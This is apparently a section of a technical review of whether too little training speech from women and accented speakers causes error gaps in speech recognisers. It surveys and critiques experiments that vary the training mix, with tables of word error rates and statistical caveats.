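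Women are a minority of the transcribed speakers in all ten of the largest languages in *VoxPopuli* (2021), a corpus of European Parliament speech. Their share is 29.6% in English, 23.7% in Polish and 40.6% in Spanish. These are shares of speakers, not of hours, and the two differed by ten points in French broadcasts. The corpus also has about 400,000 hours of untranscribed speech for pre-training, but the paper doesn't list the gender of those speakers. Developers can record this information. *LeBenchmark 2.0* (2023) describes a French pre-training collection labelled with the type of speech and the speaker's gender.

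### Undisclosed training data

Outsiders cannot make such comparisons for Whisper or SeamlessM4T because OpenAI and Meta have not disclosed the gender make-up of the training data. The same problem applies to accent. Roll and Graham attribute the gap between L1 and L2 speakers to models being optimised for majority data, but they describe the training data only by total hours. It is unknown how many of those hours contain L2 English, so any claim that Whisper misrecognises a particular accent because it was trained on too few recordings is an inference from its errors.

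There are partial ways around this. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built OWSM, which Metzger and colleagues describe as a near-replication of Whisper with open data. Outsiders could count the speakers in its training data wherever the collections are labelled, though the counts would describe OWSM, not Whisper. Companies could also estimate the gender mix of their own data with software that classifies voices, as researchers have done for large amounts of French radio and television. Such software would label everyone female or male by the sound of their voice, and would not count accents.

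## Experiments that change the share of women in the training data

Researchers test directly whether a shortage of women's speech causes errors by training the same recogniser several times, changing only the mix of speakers, and comparing the results on one set of test recordings. The study of French broadcasts had only one training mix, so it could not make this comparison. Most of the experiments use LibriSpeech, whose training recordings include 465 hours of audiobooks read by women and 496 hours read by men. Researchers can create an imbalance in either direction by leaving out some of the recordings.

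### Three mixes of audiobook readers

Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, built three training sets of 3,816 books each, in which women read 30%, 50% or 70% of the books. They trained an encoder-decoder recogniser from scratch on each set, and two more on smaller sets of 2,671 books each, one read only by men and the other only by women. They tested all five on the "clean" part of LibriSpeech, in which 40 other people read 87 books.

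| Training set | Books | WER, women | WER, men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men only | 2,671 | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.6 |
| 30% women | 3,816 | 10.9% | 8.3% | 2.6 |
| 50% women | 3,816 | 11.0% | 9.1% | 1.9 |
| 70% women | 3,816 | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| Women only | 2,671 | 10.9% | 12.7% | −1.8 |

The gap shrinks steadily as women's share rises, as the training-data explanation predicts. But most of the benefit to women came from including any women's books at all. Adding 1,145 women's books to the men-only set gives roughly the 30% set, which lowered women's WER by 3.8 points. The 50% set has another 763 women's books but brought no further improvement. Men's results follow the same pattern. Their WER was 12.7% with no men's books, and 8.3% with either 1,145 or 2,671. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, a 2025 paper on measuring bias, similarly summarises the research as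 showing that a skew towards women does not harm men unless the training data contain only women.

Under the working definition given earlier, unequal representation is the main cause of a gap if equal representation would remove more than half of it. Whether it meets that definition here depends on how unequal the data were to begin with. Raising the share of women from 30% to 50% removed 0.7 points of the 2.6-point gap, about a quarter. Going from only men to 50% women removed 3.7 points of the 5.6-point gap, about two thirds, although the balanced set was also larger.

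Of the three mixed sets, only the 30% set showed a gap that was significant at the team's chosen 1% level (p = 0.003, against 0.04 and 0.10 for the other two). These p-values are too small because the test treated the 87 books as independent samples, although only 40 people read them.

The team then checked how much of the variation had nothing to do with gender. Training three times on the same balanced set with different seeds made no significant difference, but choosing different readers did. Two more balanced sets, with randomly selected readers, gave average WERs of 9.3% and 7.7%. That difference of 1.7 points is about as large as the gap between women and men. The original balanced set had given 10.2%, so three sets with the same size and gender mix ranged over 2.5 points, twice the range of the three different gender mixes. Garnerin and colleagues suspect that the important factor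 is how closely the voices in the training set resemble those in the test. Maison and Estève (2023) fine-tuned a French wav2vec 2.0 on training sets of fixed size but different make-up, and *Some voices are too common*, their paper on the results, also stresses the diversity of speakers.

### Training on one gender only

Two other teams trained recognisers on speech from only women or only men. Agarwal and Zesch (2021), in *Robustness of end-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, used German recordings, in many of which volunteers read the same sentences. A recogniser does much better on sentences that were in its training data, which could hide any effect of gender. On one collection, removing the repeated sentences raised the WER from 14.9% to 66.9%. They therefore kept the training and test sentences separate, and had women and men read the same test sentences.

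In *Gender domain adaptation for automatic speech recognition*, Sokolov and Savchenko (2020) trained one model on the men's half of LibriSpeech, one on the women's half and one on both.

| Test recordings | Speakers tested | Trained on men | Trained on women | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German sentences | Women | 87.4% | 55.2% | – |
| German sentences | Men | 63.5% | 88.3% | – |
| LibriSpeech "clean" | Women | 9.8% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
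| LibriSpeech "clean" | Men | 7.4% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| LibriSpeech "other" | Women | 18.4% | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| LibriSpeech "other" | Men | 17.4% | 20.0% | 11.2% |

In every case, the gender missing from the training data had the higher error rate. The German recognisers were too inaccurate to use, but the reversal is large and would be hard to explain if women's voices were simply harder to recognise. In the LibriSpeech experiments, each gender also gained from the other's recordings. Adding the women's half to the men's lowered men's WER on "clean" from 7.4% to 4.0%, which the team attributes to the amount of data almost doubling.

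These results can also separate the effect of the training mix from that of the test recordings. Let the gap be women's WER minus men's, and suppose that it has two parts. One part, *t*, comes from the test recordings and is the same whatever the training data. The other part, *m*, is what women lose relative to men when the training data contain only men, and what they gain when the data contain only women. Then

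gap (trained on men) = t + m

gap (trained on women) = t − m

and half the sum of the two gaps is *t*. A recogniser trained on both genders equally should have a gap close to *t*.

| Experiment | Trained on men | Trained on women | t | m | Measured gap, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garnerin and colleagues, "clean" | 5.6 | −1.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Sokolov and Savchenko, "clean" | 2.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
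| Sokolov and Savchenko, "other" | 1.0 | −5.3 | −2.2 | 3.2 | −1.9 |

The estimates of *t* come close to the measured gaps, although the single-gender models were trained on less data. The sign of *t* depends on the test set, because women did worse on "clean" and better on "other". Liu, Veliche and Peng found the same reversal in their audit. The gap that remains after balanced training therefore probably depends more on who reads in each test set than on women's voices in general.

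Equal hours of training speech can also leave a wide gap. Zuluaga-Gomez, Prasad and colleagues (*How Does Pre-trained Wav2Vec 2.0 Perform on Domain-Shifted ASR?*, 2022) fine-tuned separate wav2vec 2.0 models for women and men on simulated air traffic control speech, then tested each model on speakers of the same gender. With one hour of training speech, the word error rate was 36.7% for men and 17.6% for women. With three and a half hours, it was 28.7% for men and 12.4% for women.

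Models that the team had fine-tuned on other air traffic collections also did better on the women's recordings, by 5 points in one case and 8 in the other. The women spoke faster than the men, so speaking rate does not explain their advantage. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues suggest that wav2vec 2.0 may have acquired a bias in pre-training. But the whole collection has only ten speakers, all non-native, and one or two men who spoke unclearly could produce a gap this wide.

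### The gender mix in pre-training

Developers often pre-train on speech without transcripts, and may not know what share of it comes from women. In *Don't Speak Too Fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) tested whether that share matters. They pre-trained two small networks on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with women supplying 0%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the speech, and drew at least three random samples for each mix. They measured how well a simple classifier could use each network's output for five tasks. The task closest to speech recognition was identifying phonemes, the individual sounds of speech.

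Networks pre-trained on speech from only one gender usually did worst. Adding a small amount of speech from the other gender made them as accurate as networks pre-trained on balanced data, and sometimes more accurate. With one of the two networks, phoneme errors on women's speech rose quickly as men's share of the pre-training data grew, and the reverse happened for men. Including 10–20% women's speech was enough to close the gap. With the other network, results varied more between random samples of the same mix. Both networks had only three layers and got about half of the phonemes wrong even after balanced pre-training, so the results may not apply to the word error rates of a full recogniser.

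In *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems*, Zanon Boito, Besacier and colleagues (2022) pre-trained one French wav2vec 2.0 model on about 1,000 hours of women's speech and another on about 1,000 hours of men's. They compared these with three existing models pre-trained on speech from both genders. They then trained recognisers on 68 hours of transcribed TED talks, half from each gender. In one version they froze the pre-trained network and used only its output, and in the other they fine-tuned the whole network.

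| Pre-training speech | Hours | Frozen: women | Frozen: men | Fine-tuned: women | Fine-tuned: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 1,041 | 22.3% | 25.7% | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Men only | 1,006 | 23.4% | 25.4% | 18.5% | 21.0% |
| 52.5% women | 1,096 | 22.9% | 25.9% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| 35% women | 2,933 | 20.9% | 22.1% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| 13% women, 63% unlabelled | 7,739 | 21.3% | 23.1% | 13.2% | 15.9% |

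Women had a lower error rate than men in all ten comparisons, even when the pre-training data contained no speech from women. With the frozen networks, pre-training on speech from the speaker's own gender helped only slightly, by 1.1 points for women and 0.3 for men.

After fine-tuning, pre-training on a single gender raised the WER by about 5 points for both women and men, so men did far worse after 1,000 hours of men's speech than after about 1,100 mixed hours. This is surprising because a shortage of one gender's speech should hurt that gender most. Zanon Boito and colleagues suggest that mixed speech gives fine-tuning a better starting point. The single-gender models may also have been less well trained. They were stopped after 125,000 updates because the software was unstable, while the mixed model of similar size had 200,000. The team considers the models comparable because the single-gender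 ones had reached a lower loss, but it did not repeat any run. The test also had only ten speakers, six men and four women. Among the three mixed models, varying the share of women from 35% to 52.5% made almost no difference.

### Fine-tuning a pre-trained recogniser

Once a recogniser has learned from both genders, the gender mix in later training seems to matter little. Sokolov and Savchenko continued training their full LibriSpeech model on men's speech alone. Men's WER fell by 0.2 points on each test set and women's barely changed. When they continued on women's speech alone, women's WER fell by 0.2 points on the "other" test set and not at all on the "clean" one.

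In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper small on 11 selections of 2,671 LibriSpeech chapters, raising women's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They tested each version on "other".

| Women's share of fine-tuning data | WER, women | WER, men |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.7% | 9.1% |
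| 0% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| 40% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| 90% | 9.3% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

The smallest gap, 0.06 points, came from fine-tuning on no women. This does not show that women's speech is unnecessary, because Whisper had already been trained on 680,000 hours of audio, which must have included a great many women. The fine-tuning set was less than a thousandth of that size. Fine-tuning on men's audiobooks also taught the model things that were useful for women's audiobooks, such as the style of reading and the way LibriSpeech transcripts are written. The men-only model that Garnerin's team trained from scratch had no earlier training on women's speech, and its WER was 5.6 points higher for women than for men.

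ElGhazaly and colleagues recommend a share of 60–70% women as the best compromise between accuracy and fairness, but their results are too erratic to show that any share is best. When the share rose from 70% to 80%, WER rose by 2.1 points for women and 2.6 for men. A change that small in the training data is unlikely to have made the model so much worse for both. Across the 11 mixes, women's share has a correlation of 0.07 with women's WER and 0.36 with men's, and a correlation would have to be about 0.60 to be significant. The team reports one run for each mix, so the 70% model may have done best by chance. The test set has 33 speakers, and by the formula given earlier, a test with 16 speakers per group can reliably detect only a gap about as large as the standard deviation between individuals.

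The starting gap of 2.6 points is also doubtful. In *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All* (ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues, 2025), published nine months later, Whisper small had a WER of 7.3% for women and 7.9% for men on the same test set before any fine-tuning. For the later paper, the team standardised the text of the transcripts before scoring, a step that the earlier paper does not mention. This probably explains why the results differ. If so, some of the errors that fine-tuning appeared to fix in the first experiment were only differences in spelling and formatting.

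The later paper compares several ways to narrow gender gaps when fine-tuning on Meta's Fair-Speech dataset. One method balances the training recordings, 54% of which came from women, by sampling equal amounts from each gender. Another adds copies of recordings converted to a voice of the opposite gender. A third, contrastive learning, adds a penalty when the network represents the same sentence differently for a woman and a man. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on Fair-Speech, LibriSpeech, video calls between friends with many accents, and CognoSpeak, a collection of recordings in which British patients, some with dementia, talk to a computerised interviewer. The table gives the WER for women, then men.

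| Fine-tuning | Learning rate | Fair-Speech | LibriSpeech "other" | CognoSpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.1% / 15.2% | 7.3% / 7.9% | 20.1% / 21.1% |
| Original mix | 0.00001 | 5.2% / 8.4% | 12.6% / 13.1% | 43.6% / 42.2% |
| Contrastive, low weight | 0.00001 | 5.2% / 9.3% | 11.2% / 12.4% | 46.3% / 43.1% |
| Balanced mix | 0.0000001 | 5.7% / 10.1% | 8.0% / 8.8% | 16.6% / 17.5% |
| Converted voices added | 0.0000001 | 5.5% / 9.9% | 8.4% / 9.3% | 17.6% / 18.7% |
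| Contrastive, high weight | 0.0000001 | 5.6% / 10.1% | 8.2% / 9.0% | 19.3% / 20.8% |

ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that balancing the data works more consistently across new settings than plain fine-tuning. But the two methods also used different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the network's weights. The team chose the rate for each method that gave the fewest errors on held-out Fair-Speech recordings, and the rate for the balanced mix was a hundred times lower. In the table, the methods with the high rate did very well on Fair-Speech and badly elsewhere, as a network does when it adapts too closely to one collection. Those with the low rate changed less and held up better, whatever they did to the data. Balancing only moved the share of women from 54% to 50%, which can hardly explain such a difference.

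Fine-tuning on Fair-Speech helped men more than women, even though men supplied fewer of the recordings. With the original gender mix, WER fell by 6.8 points for men and 1.8 for women. Men had started with many more errors, and Herron and colleagues argue that this was partly because of who took part.

### Differences between training runs

Most of these experiments trained one model for each mix, so a difference between two mixes could come from random variation between training runs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) measured how much a gap changes when only the random seed changes. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a recogniser with an LLM decoder, six times on the same 460 hours of LibriSpeech. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed affected little besides the order of the recordings.

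On held-out LibriSpeech recordings, the six models' WERs were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice they differed by up to 8.6 points, which testing only on LibriSpeech would not have revealed, and the model with the lowest WER on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. On Fair-Speech, the WER for Black speakers varied by 4.7 points between seeds, while the usual confidence interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.8 points wide.

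Gender gaps depended less on the seed than ethnic gaps did. The team also varied how much the adapter compressed the audio before passing it to the decoder. Compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the gender gap and the seed for 9.4%. Even so, the seed moved the gender gap enough to matter. The ratio between the higher and the lower group's WER had a standard deviation of 0.193 over the six seeds. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.193, and it must exceed 1.96 times that to be distinguishable from chance:

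1.96 × √2 × 0.193 = 0.53

If men's WER is 1.5 times women's with one training set and 1.9 times with another, one run of each cannot show that the training set caused the difference, because results also vary with the random seed. Ginjala and colleagues warn that six seeds give only a rough estimate, and they report that the spread across seeds was smaller after training on twice as much speech.

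With Garnerin's three mixed training sets, women's WER was 1.31, 1.21 and 1.16 times men's, and these ratios are much too close together to pass the test. The men-only and women-only models had ratios of 1.61 and 0.86, and that difference of 0.75 does pass. Across the 11 Whisper mixes, the ratio ranged from 0.80 to 1.09, so no two mixes differ by enough. The threshold may be too strict for LibriSpeech, because it comes from a different model and from Fair-Speech, where gender gaps are unusually wide. The seed is also not the only source of chance variation in the large experiments, and in Garnerin's results the choice of readers mattered more.

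There is good evidence that leaving one gender out of the training data altogether makes recognition worse for that gender. Three separate experiments that trained recognisers from scratch, in English and German, found this effect, and the gap changed direction with the gender left out. When women make up roughly 30% to 70% of the training data, changing their share has little effect on the gap, and in most of the experiments the effect is no larger than that of a new seed or a new selection of readers. Many real collections fall near the edge of this range or outside it. Women supplied 23% of the speaking time in the French broadcast data and 29% of the gender-labelled English clips in Common Voice. The only experiments on shares of 10–20% are the phoneme tests, where such a share was nearly enough, and the Whisper mixes, where the results were too erratic to show whether it was.

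### Recognisers trained on far more speech

Every recogniser these teams trained from scratch learned from less than 1,000 hours of speech. Whisper learned from about 700 times as much, and the encoder of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR from about 40,000 times as much. At 1,000 hours, more data of almost any kind still reduces errors sharply. The design Garnerin's team used had a WER of 4.2% on "clean" when trained on all of LibriSpeech, but 9–10% when trained on their sets with 30% fewer books.

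A million-hour collection with 20% women contains 200,000 hours of women's speech. Adding more may barely improve accuracy for women, so the imbalance may have little effect on them. It could still matter if the more common voices dominate training, or if the women in the collection are mostly reading from scripts. None of the experiments varied the share of women in a training set that large.

The experiments relied mainly on audiobooks, read sentences and TED talks, but in the French broadcasts the gender gap was widest in spontaneous speech. Audiobook results can't show whether more recordings of women in conversation would have closed that gap.

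A convincing test would train a large recogniser on several mixes of women's and men's speech, with several random seeds and several selections of speakers for each mix, and measure error rates on conversational speech. If individuals' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, as assumed earlier, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 880 speakers of each gender. Meta's Casual Conversations, with 3,011 participants, is large enough.

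## Experiments that add accented speech to the training data

To test the effect of accent, researchers usually take a recogniser trained on mostly standard speech and add accented recordings to its training data. They cannot easily leave recordings out, as they did for gender, because most collections contain little speech in any accent but the most common one. Errors almost always fall, but the new recordings also tend to add hours, speakers and a new kind of audio, and any of these could be responsible for the improvement.

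### Jamaican Patois

One of the largest gains came from training on songs. For *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025) collected 42.6 hours of Jamaican music with hand-made transcripts. Whisper large, without further training, had a WER of 89% on this music, which is in Patois, a creole related to English. They then fine-tuned four smaller versions of Whisper on 20, 35 or 40 hours of the songs.

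| Hours of training audio | Tiny | Base | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79% | 69% | 51% | 40% |
| 35 | 73% | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| 40 | 70% | 58% | 41% | 30% |

Even the tiny model, about a fiftieth of the size of Whisper large, did better than the large one. Madden and colleagues fitted a power law to the twelve results. With WER as a fraction, M as the number of weights in the model and D as the hours of training audio,

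WER = 158 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

Doubling the hours cuts the WER by about 17% (a factor of 2^(−0.269), or 0.83). Halving the WER takes about 13 times as many hours (2^(1/0.269)). The medium model, at 30% after 40 hours, would therefore need more than 500 hours to reach 15%, and about 31,000 to reach 5%, the rate that Madden and colleagues give for Whisper large on standard English.

These extrapolations are rough because the fit covers only 20 to 40 hours. It also uses the same exponent for all four models, although doubling the data cut errors by 11% for the tiny model and 25% for the medium one. At the medium model's rate, halving the errors would take about five times as much data, not thirteen. The formula also assumes that errors would keep falling towards zero as data is added, so it cannot be used to predict whether a gap would remain.

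### Remedy and cause

The fall from 89% to 30% shows that fine-tuning on more data can reduce errors on Patois songs, but not that a lack of Patois recordings caused most of the gap between 89% and 5%. The 89% is for singing over instruments, and Whisper would probably make many errors on English songs too. Fine-tuning adapted the models to Patois, to music and to how these transcribers spell Patois, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

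A remedy can also work on a problem that its absence didn't cause. Reading glasses help people with poor eyesight, but a lack of glasses did not damage their eyes. In the invented example given earlier, group B's bad phone lines raised its error floor, and extra hours of training speech still lowered its errors.

To measure how much of any improvement comes from the accent itself, researchers need a control, such as a second recogniser fine-tuned on the same amount of standard speech from the same source. Few accent experiments include one. Testing whether training data is the main cause of the gap would also require equal representation of accents at every stage of training, which hardly any experiments have.

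### Gains without the accent

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Das, Bodapati and colleagues (2021) took a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech and tested it on seven accents in Common Voice. As a control, they then fine-tuned it on Common Voice recordings from American speakers only.

| Training | WER, US | WER, six other accents | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech only | 15.6% | 25.7% | 10.0 | 1.6 |
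| Plus US speech from Common Voice | 9.0% | 19.4% | 10.4 | 2.2 |

Recognition improved for all six other accents, although the recogniser had received no new speech in any of them. Indian speakers' WER fell from 38.5% to 26.0%. If Das and colleagues had fine-tuned on Indian recordings and seen the same fall, the added Indian speech would have looked like the reason. They attribute the gain to the change from formal audiobooks to Common Voice's more informal sentences. But they divided the clips at random, so some test sentences were probably in the training set too, which may explain part of the gain. Agarwal and Zesch excluded such repeated sentences in their German experiments.

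The gap in percentage points barely changed, and the ratio grew. Adding untranscribed speech from the six accents, using a training method that discourages the network from distinguishing accents, lowered the average WER for those accents only from 19.4% to 19.3%.

In *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024), Kim, Lu and colleagues at Google trained a classifier to recognise accents and used it to pick out ("mine") Indian-accented speech from a very large collection of YouTube audio. They also tried clustering, which groups similar-sounding recordings and needs no examples labelled as Indian. They then gave a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech one of several sets of additional speech, all similar in size and each mixed with some American speech from Common Voice. The control set left out Indian-accented speech.

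| Added YouTube speech | WER, Indian accent |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8% |
| Random sample without Indian accents | 16.2% |
| Random sample | 15.2% |
| Indian accents found by clustering | 14.4% |
| Indian accents found by the classifier | 13.7% |

Nearly nine tenths of the total improvement for Indian-accented speakers, 20.6 of 23.1 points, came without any Indian-accented speech that the classifier could detect. WER for American speakers fell from 24.2% to about 12% whichever YouTube speech the team added. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from 12.6 points to 4.3 with the non-Indian sample, and to about 2, less than half as much, with the mined Indian-accented speech.

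This is some of the best evidence that a shortage of accented speech causes part of an accent gap. It does not test equal representation, since the mined speech was chosen to be Indian, and the paper reports one result for each addition. The labels are also unreliable. When the researchers listened to a sample of clips labeled American that their network had grouped with the Indian ones, every clip in the sample sounded closer to Indian English. If such clips raised the American group's error rate, the true gap is wider than the measured one.

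General speech from the web may help accented speakers partly because it contains so many accents. In *Accented Speech Recognition: Benchmarking, Pre-training, and Diverse Data* (2022), Aksënova, Chen and colleagues, also from Google, pre-trained a recogniser on untranscribed YouTube audio that they had not selected for accent. Its WER on the Speech Accent Archive, where most speakers learned English as a second language, fell from 8.2% to 4.7%. Pre-training on audiobooks lowered it only to 5.4%. The African American speakers recorded in Atlanta, Washington and Princeville gained less from the YouTube audio, with WER falling by 1.3 to 4.6 points.

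In a separate experiment, the same team added about 45 hours of accented speech during fine-tuning. WER on accented speech fell from 28.8% to 20.4%, while WER on short voice queries stayed at 6.7%, so the added speech did not make recognition worse for other users. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the accents, because it had no control with 45 hours of standard speech and the voice queries differ from the accented test in length and recording conditions.

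If adding general speech to the training data lowers everyone's error rate by a similar number of percentage points, error rates for minority accents can fall for years without the gap closing. That would fit the lasting gaps that Metzger and colleagues found across 16 systems.

### Speakers, hours and accents

Adding recordings can mean recruiting more people, recording the same people for longer, or choosing people with different accents. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) varied each of these separately in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*. They further trained a version of Meta's MMS on a few hours of English, Spanish or Mandarin, then tested the resulting recognisers on accents absent from the training speech, which is what "zero-shot" means here.

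The English training speakers were American audiobook readers, and the test speakers had learned English after Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic or Vietnamese. For Spanish, the team trained on Mexican speakers and tested on speakers from Spain. For Mandarin, they trained on speakers from Anhui province and tested on speakers from seven other regions. They scored the results by character error rate, which is like WER but counts characters instead of words.

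In the first experiment, the total amount of speech stayed the same while the number of speakers rose, so each person contributed less.

| Language | Total training speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish | 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin | 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

Training on more speakers lowered the error rate in every language. The large fall for Mandarin came from a recogniser that had barely learned the task. With 5 hours of Mandarin, going from one speaker to 15 lowered the error rate only from 23.1% to 21.3%. In English and Spanish, the benefit began to level off within the range the team tested.

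Extra hours of speech also helped, and helped more when they came from more people. To isolate the effect of hours, the team trained on up to 40 hours of speech from a single American reader. Errors on other American speakers kept falling as the hours increased, but errors on second-language speakers stayed at around 20%. This supports the earlier point that hours alone are a poor measure of representation.

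In the last experiment, Yong and colleagues kept the number of speakers and hours fixed and varied the number of accents. For English they used 20 speakers with an hour each, then replaced up to four of the Americans with one Irish, one British, one Canadian and one New Zealand speaker. Errors on the unseen accents fell, then rose. The same happened in Spanish, while in Mandarin extra accents brought no benefit. The team concludes that people collecting data for a new language should prioritize the number of speakers over the range of accents.

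That advice is reasonable for accents nobody can record, but the test of accent diversity was weak. Each added accent had only one speaker. The added English accents were all native, and there is little reason to expect a New Zealander's speech to help a recogniser with Vietnamese English. The English test set also had only six people, one for each accent. The result has no bearing on whether adding Vietnamese-accented speech helps Vietnamese speakers, and the team used models trained on the test accents as the benchmark for the others.

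Other experiments suggest that it matters which accents are added. In *AccentFold*, Owodunni, Yadavalli and colleagues (2024) studied 41 African accents of English that were missing from the training data. For each one they chose 20 other accents to fine-tune on, either at random, by geographical distance, or by how similarly a network trained to recognise accents represented them. The average WER was 36.7% with random accents, 34.8% with the geographically nearest and 33.2% with the most similar. However, the team did not hold the amount of data constant, and accents in the collection range from around a hundred clips to thousands, so the similar accents may also have brought more speech. In a test on one accent, Bini, the choice of accents mattered less as their number grew.

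Synthetic speech based on one accented speaker can improve recognition of other people with the same accent. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers adapted a speech synthesiser to one speaker of each accent, had a language model edit the pronunciations, and generated 500 sentences. Fine-tuning on these lowered the average WER from 25.6% to 16.9% for three other Indian speakers, and from 24.3% to 16.8% for two other Korean speakers. Fine-tuning on real recordings lowered it further, to 11.4% and 12.9% respectively.

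### Equal shares in French

Speaker variety still mattered in experiments with more speakers than Yong's. In ordinary English recognition, *More Speaking or More Speakers?* (2022) reports that increasing the number of speakers from 24 to 120 within the same 10 hours of transcribed speech cut WER from 28% to 23%. The gains diminished at about 185 speakers.

Maison and Estève compared the two kinds of diversity by fine-tuning their French wav2vec 2.0 model on sets of 50,000 Common Voice recordings (about 71 hours per set). Here, "native" means the French of France and "accented" means any other accent.

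| Fine-tuning set | Speakers | WER, native | WER, accented | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 5,275 | 12.6% | 17.4% | 4.8 |
| Native only | 432 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 6.7 |
| Half native, half accented | 432 | 13.4% | 18.0% | 4.6 |
| Accented only | 432 | 14.0% | 17.6% | 3.6 |
| Balanced by age, gender and accent | 1,079 | 12.8% | 16.9% | 4.1 |

Maison and Estève stress that training on accented speech alone did no better for accented speakers than training on a random sample, but the random sample had twelve times as many speakers. Among the three sets with 432 speakers, a larger share of accented speech improved recognition for accented speakers and worsened it for native speakers. Moving from native speech alone to equal shares cut the gap between the two groups by about a third, from 6.7 points to 4.6. Training on accented speech alone still left a gap of 3.6 points,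 though that set repeated some recordings because there were too few.

By the working definition, unequal shares in the fine-tuning data were not the main cause of this gap. The main cause could still be the pre-training data, which consisted of 7,739 hours of French with almost no accented speech. Maison and Estève believe that the biases come from there, but their experiment cannot confirm it because they did not vary the pre-training.

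Training on more speakers slightly lowered the word error rate (WER) for every demographic group. The overall WER fell from 13.7% to 13.4% with all 6,756 available speakers, and to 13.3% with 9,500. A training set with one recording from each of the 6,756 speakers did about as well as much larger sets from few speakers. This matters for Common Voice in particular, because 1% of the speakers in its French training set had recorded half of the clips.

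### Second-language speakers of Dutch

Even a large reduction in errors can leave a wide gap between native and non-native speakers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating bias against non-native accents*, trained a recogniser on 380 hours of standard Dutch and tested it on another collection, in which native and non-native speakers read aloud and talk to a machine. They then added 36 hours of speech from the second collection to the training data, 14 of them non-native. Next, they added altered copies of the non-native speech, some played faster or slower and some converted to a different voice with the accent kept.

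| Training speech | Read: native | Read: non-native | Gap | Dialogue: native | Dialogue: non-native | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Dutch | 24.9% | 53.7% | 28.8 | 30.8% | 60.3% | 29.5 |
| Plus 36 hours | 5.4% | 21.2% | 15.8 | 20.1% | 36.5% | 16.4 |
| Plus altered copies | 4.8% | 18.4% | 13.6 | 19.6% | 32.2% | 12.6 |

The 36 hours cut the gap by about 45% in both kinds of speech. Recognition of native speakers also improved a great deal, because 22 of the new hours were native speech from the same collection. Native errors in read speech fell by more than three quarters, so the ratio of non-native to native error rates rose from 2.2 to 3.9. Much of the original error must have come from something the two groups shared, such as the recording conditions or the kind of sentences. The native speakers in this collection were also children, teenagers and older adults, whose speech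 a recogniser trained on standard speech may handle poorly too.

Adding 14 hours of non-native speech still left a gap of 16 points. A shortage of non-native training data could explain this, since the training set had about 400 hours of native speech. But the experiment cannot distinguish that explanation from a higher minimum error rate for language learners, who hesitate more and make mistakes that a recogniser cannot easily predict.

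Adding the new speech to the old barely changed results for other speakers. WER went from 9.6% to 9.8% on broadcast news and from 38.0% to 37.0% on telephone calls. When Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the trained recogniser on the new speech alone, non-native speech was recognised about as well, but WER rose to 30.9% on broadcast news and 48.5% on telephone calls because the recogniser lost much of what it had learned from the old speech.

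### Oversampling at Amazon

Experiments with a few dozen hours of speech can't show what happens in a large commercial system. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied a recogniser for Amazon's voice assistant, trained on hundreds of thousands of hours. Since they had no information about individual users, they looked for postal districts where at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category. They chose the category with the largest drop in the recogniser's confidence, but the paper does not name it. Its 431 districts supplied 0.8% of the training speech.

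The team raised that share to 9%, using transcripts made by a stronger recogniser. WER fell by 5% for the group and rose by 1.6% for everyone else. The relative gap narrowed from 56.3% to 46.2%, or by about a fifth. Part of the narrowing came from the rise in everyone else's WER. Without that rise, the gap would have been about 48.5%.

Under the Patois law, eleven times as much speech would have cut the group's errors by nearly half. The actual gain was much smaller, which suggests that data shortages explain less of a gap once a group has hundreds of hours of speech. Even in a training set of 100,000 hours, a 0.8% share is 800 hours. But errors in the machine-made transcripts of the added speech would also have limited what the recogniser could learn. People found the group's speech harder to transcribe too. All three human transcribers disagreed with one another on 26% of its recordings,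 against 17% for other users. Dheram and colleagues suspect this is because transcribers hear such speech less often, though poor audio would have the same effect.

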